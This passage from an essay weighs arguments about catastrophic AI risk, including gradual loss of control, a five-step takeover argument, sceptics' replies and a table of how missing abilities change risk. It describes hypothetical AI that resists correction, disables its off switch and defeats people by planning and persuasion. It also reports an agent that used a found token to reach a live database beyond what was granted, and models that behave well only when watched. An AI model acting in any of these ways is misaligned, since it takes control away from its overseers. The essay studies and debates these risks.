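Gradual loss of control could happen without any person intending it or any machine planning it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as an unintentional risk involving many systems, whose competence may vary. But the systems would have to be good enough to replace people. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues assume AI will become more capable than human experts in many fields. This could happen one field at a time, with different systems for each, so it doesn't clearly require a single machine with broad understanding.

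A lack of common sense might even slow the process. Bundy expects employers to automate work with many narrow systems, which would need people to coordinate them and handle unusual cases. As long as the systems need this help, employers will still need workers, although Bundy leaves open whether everyone would have a living income. His argument assumes that employers will notice what the machines can't do. If Dennett is right that people hand authority to machines that are not up to the job, people could both lose control and get worse decisions.

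Jedlička objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would limit the damage. People protest and organise, but in these scenarios society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

Jedlička is right to expect resistance, but resistance works only if people have leverage. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of influence, so resistance would have to come early. Jedlička also thinks conflict over AI could itself be destructive. Customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to transform society might cause upheaval before it does. His objection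 is a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it gives little reason to think the future is safer.

### A machine that plans against people

In the largest harm that anyone predicts, a capable machine defeats humanity on purpose, as a means to some other goal. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning, which draws heavily on Bostrom, roughly as follows:

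1. People cannot specify exactly what they want, so they give the machine a faulty goal.
2. Almost any goal gives the machine reasons to stay in operation, gather resources, become more intelligent and protect its goal from change.
3. The machine improves its own intelligence, and each improvement makes the next one easier, until it is far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice the mistake and try to correct it, the machine resists.
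5. By then it is so much better than people at planning and persuasion that they cannot regain control.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, hold a particularly pessimistic version of this view. They summarised it in a 2025 book whose title is their conclusion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the book as terrified.

The program at the pumping station has a faulty goal and disables its off switch, so it fits the first step and part of the second and fourth. But it could not take over the world, because it has no information about anything beyond its pumps. To defeat people trying to stop it, a machine would have to predict what they will do, recover when its predictions fail, and work in places it has never seen. This requires broad functional understanding, as the theorem about world models suggests. The takeover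 scenario therefore becomes harder to dismiss as machines succeed at longer and less familiar tasks.

Estimates of the danger differ widely. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, and Prospect reports that Hinton called this "not unreasonable". But Michael Vermeer, a RAND researcher quoted by the Los Angeles Times, said that such figures look like forecasts but are closer to prophecies, because they depend on assumptions nobody can test.

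The overall estimate is sensitive to the probability given to each of the five steps. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 33 percent for the whole argument, while someone who gives each step 40 percent arrives at about 1 percent. They can differ this much without either of them making an arithmetic mistake or ignoring a known fact. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern when they used language models to analyse interviews from a podcast. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current technology and both regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

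Many sceptics think that people would have several chances to stop such a machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building one. Others point out that until the whole economy ran without people, the machine would need them to supply its electricity and computer chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the best chances come before the machine exists and the later ones are the least reliable, because a superintelligent machine is by definition better than people at almost everything, including earning money and persuading others.

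Huemer answers that intelligence alone can't overcome every constraint. A genius locked in a prison cell stays there even if the guards are much less clever, and he thinks people will probably give themselves a similar advantage over any powerful machine. But that advantage lasts only as long as people choose to keep it, and companies already let AI systems write and run the software they depend on.

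### Arguments for a lower ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will become more and more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They think people can limit how much power a capable system gets. They also think a machine like Bostrom's paperclip maker would never get far, because a system has to perform well on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Any system that took orders too literally or lacked common sense would fail in this way.

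This should catch failures that are common and visible. It works less well for a rare failure that many systems share, like the pharmacies' blind spot, which had about a 69 percent chance of going undetected in a year's trial. Organisations also give systems power by mistake. An agent at PocketOS found a token that gave it access to the live database, though the founder had never decided to trust it with that access. A system that can predict what its testers want may also behave well only while good behaviour is required. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to help detect it.

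Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that careless companies do badly in the market. Among driverless car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise and Uber's driverless unit failed. This is encouraging, but the correction came after cars had hurt people, and a society can learn this way only from disasters it survives. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention that market pressure was arguably not enough for social media, partly because it is hard to prove what caused the harm.

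Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make this prediction look less certain but don't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that small donations are weak evidence of whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic harm from a misaligned machine, meaning one that acts against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects putting such risks in a separate category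 and giving them low priority. The asteroid comparison partly supports this reply, because astronomers took the 2 percent chance seriously enough to make more measurements, and the risk could be dismissed only after they had.

The argument for a low ceiling on harm also has a limited scope. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, where Bundy, Bishop and Huemer see the danger. They also do not expect slow adoption to restrain criminals, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change how they work, as they point out in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They hope to limit the damage through resilience measures, such as screening orders for synthetic biological material and helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software. But they admit that governments have done little of this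 so far, so how much damage an attacker could do depends partly on work that still has to be done.

Marcus thinks the harm could be greater, but still short of extinction. He separates the risk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a person can, from the risk of "mediocre AI" that is unreliable but has many users and wide access to the world. He thinks access matters more than intelligence. In 2023 he warned that criminals and terrorists using such systems might cause a nuclear war or a pandemic worse than covid-19, and that many people could die.

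Marcus worries much less about human extinction. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argues that people are too widely dispersed, varied and resilient for everyone to die. A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that nobody needs to worry about extinction by 2030, although many of the other risks are real.

Dispersal protects people well against accidents, because nothing pursues the survivors. It would protect them less well against a machine that had a reason to search for survivors and could do so. It would not protect them against a permanent loss of control, which could happen while everyone was still alive.

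### How each lack changes the risk

A missing ability can make a machine more or less dangerous, depending on how the harm would come about. The table below compares machines that have the same task and authority and differ only in which abilities they lack. In practice, people would probably give more authority to a machine that understood more, which could cancel out some of the benefit of that understanding.

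The effect on misuse is the hardest to judge, because a machine without common sense will write clumsier lies but will also miss signs that a request is part of a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a capable model often cannot tell whether a persuasive e-mail is for marketing or for fraud, because it doesn't see what the user will do with the e-mail.

| What the machine lacks | Risk of accidents | Risk of misuse | Risk of strategic harm |
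|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic meaning | Unchanged, if the machine is equally competent | Unchanged, for the same reason | Unchanged, for the same reason |
| Functional understanding | Raised, because the machine predicts the effects of its actions badly | Lowered for difficult crimes, though an expert can fill the gaps | Lowered, because long plans fail |
| Common sense | Raised, because the machine misses what matters in unusual situations | Lowered where the crime takes improvisation, raised where the machine would otherwise have noticed the crime and refused | Lowered, because people can defeat the plan by doing something unexpected |
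| Concern for what people want | Raised, because the machine has less reason to stop and check | Raised, because the machine has less reason to refuse | Raised, because harm to people does not count against a plan |
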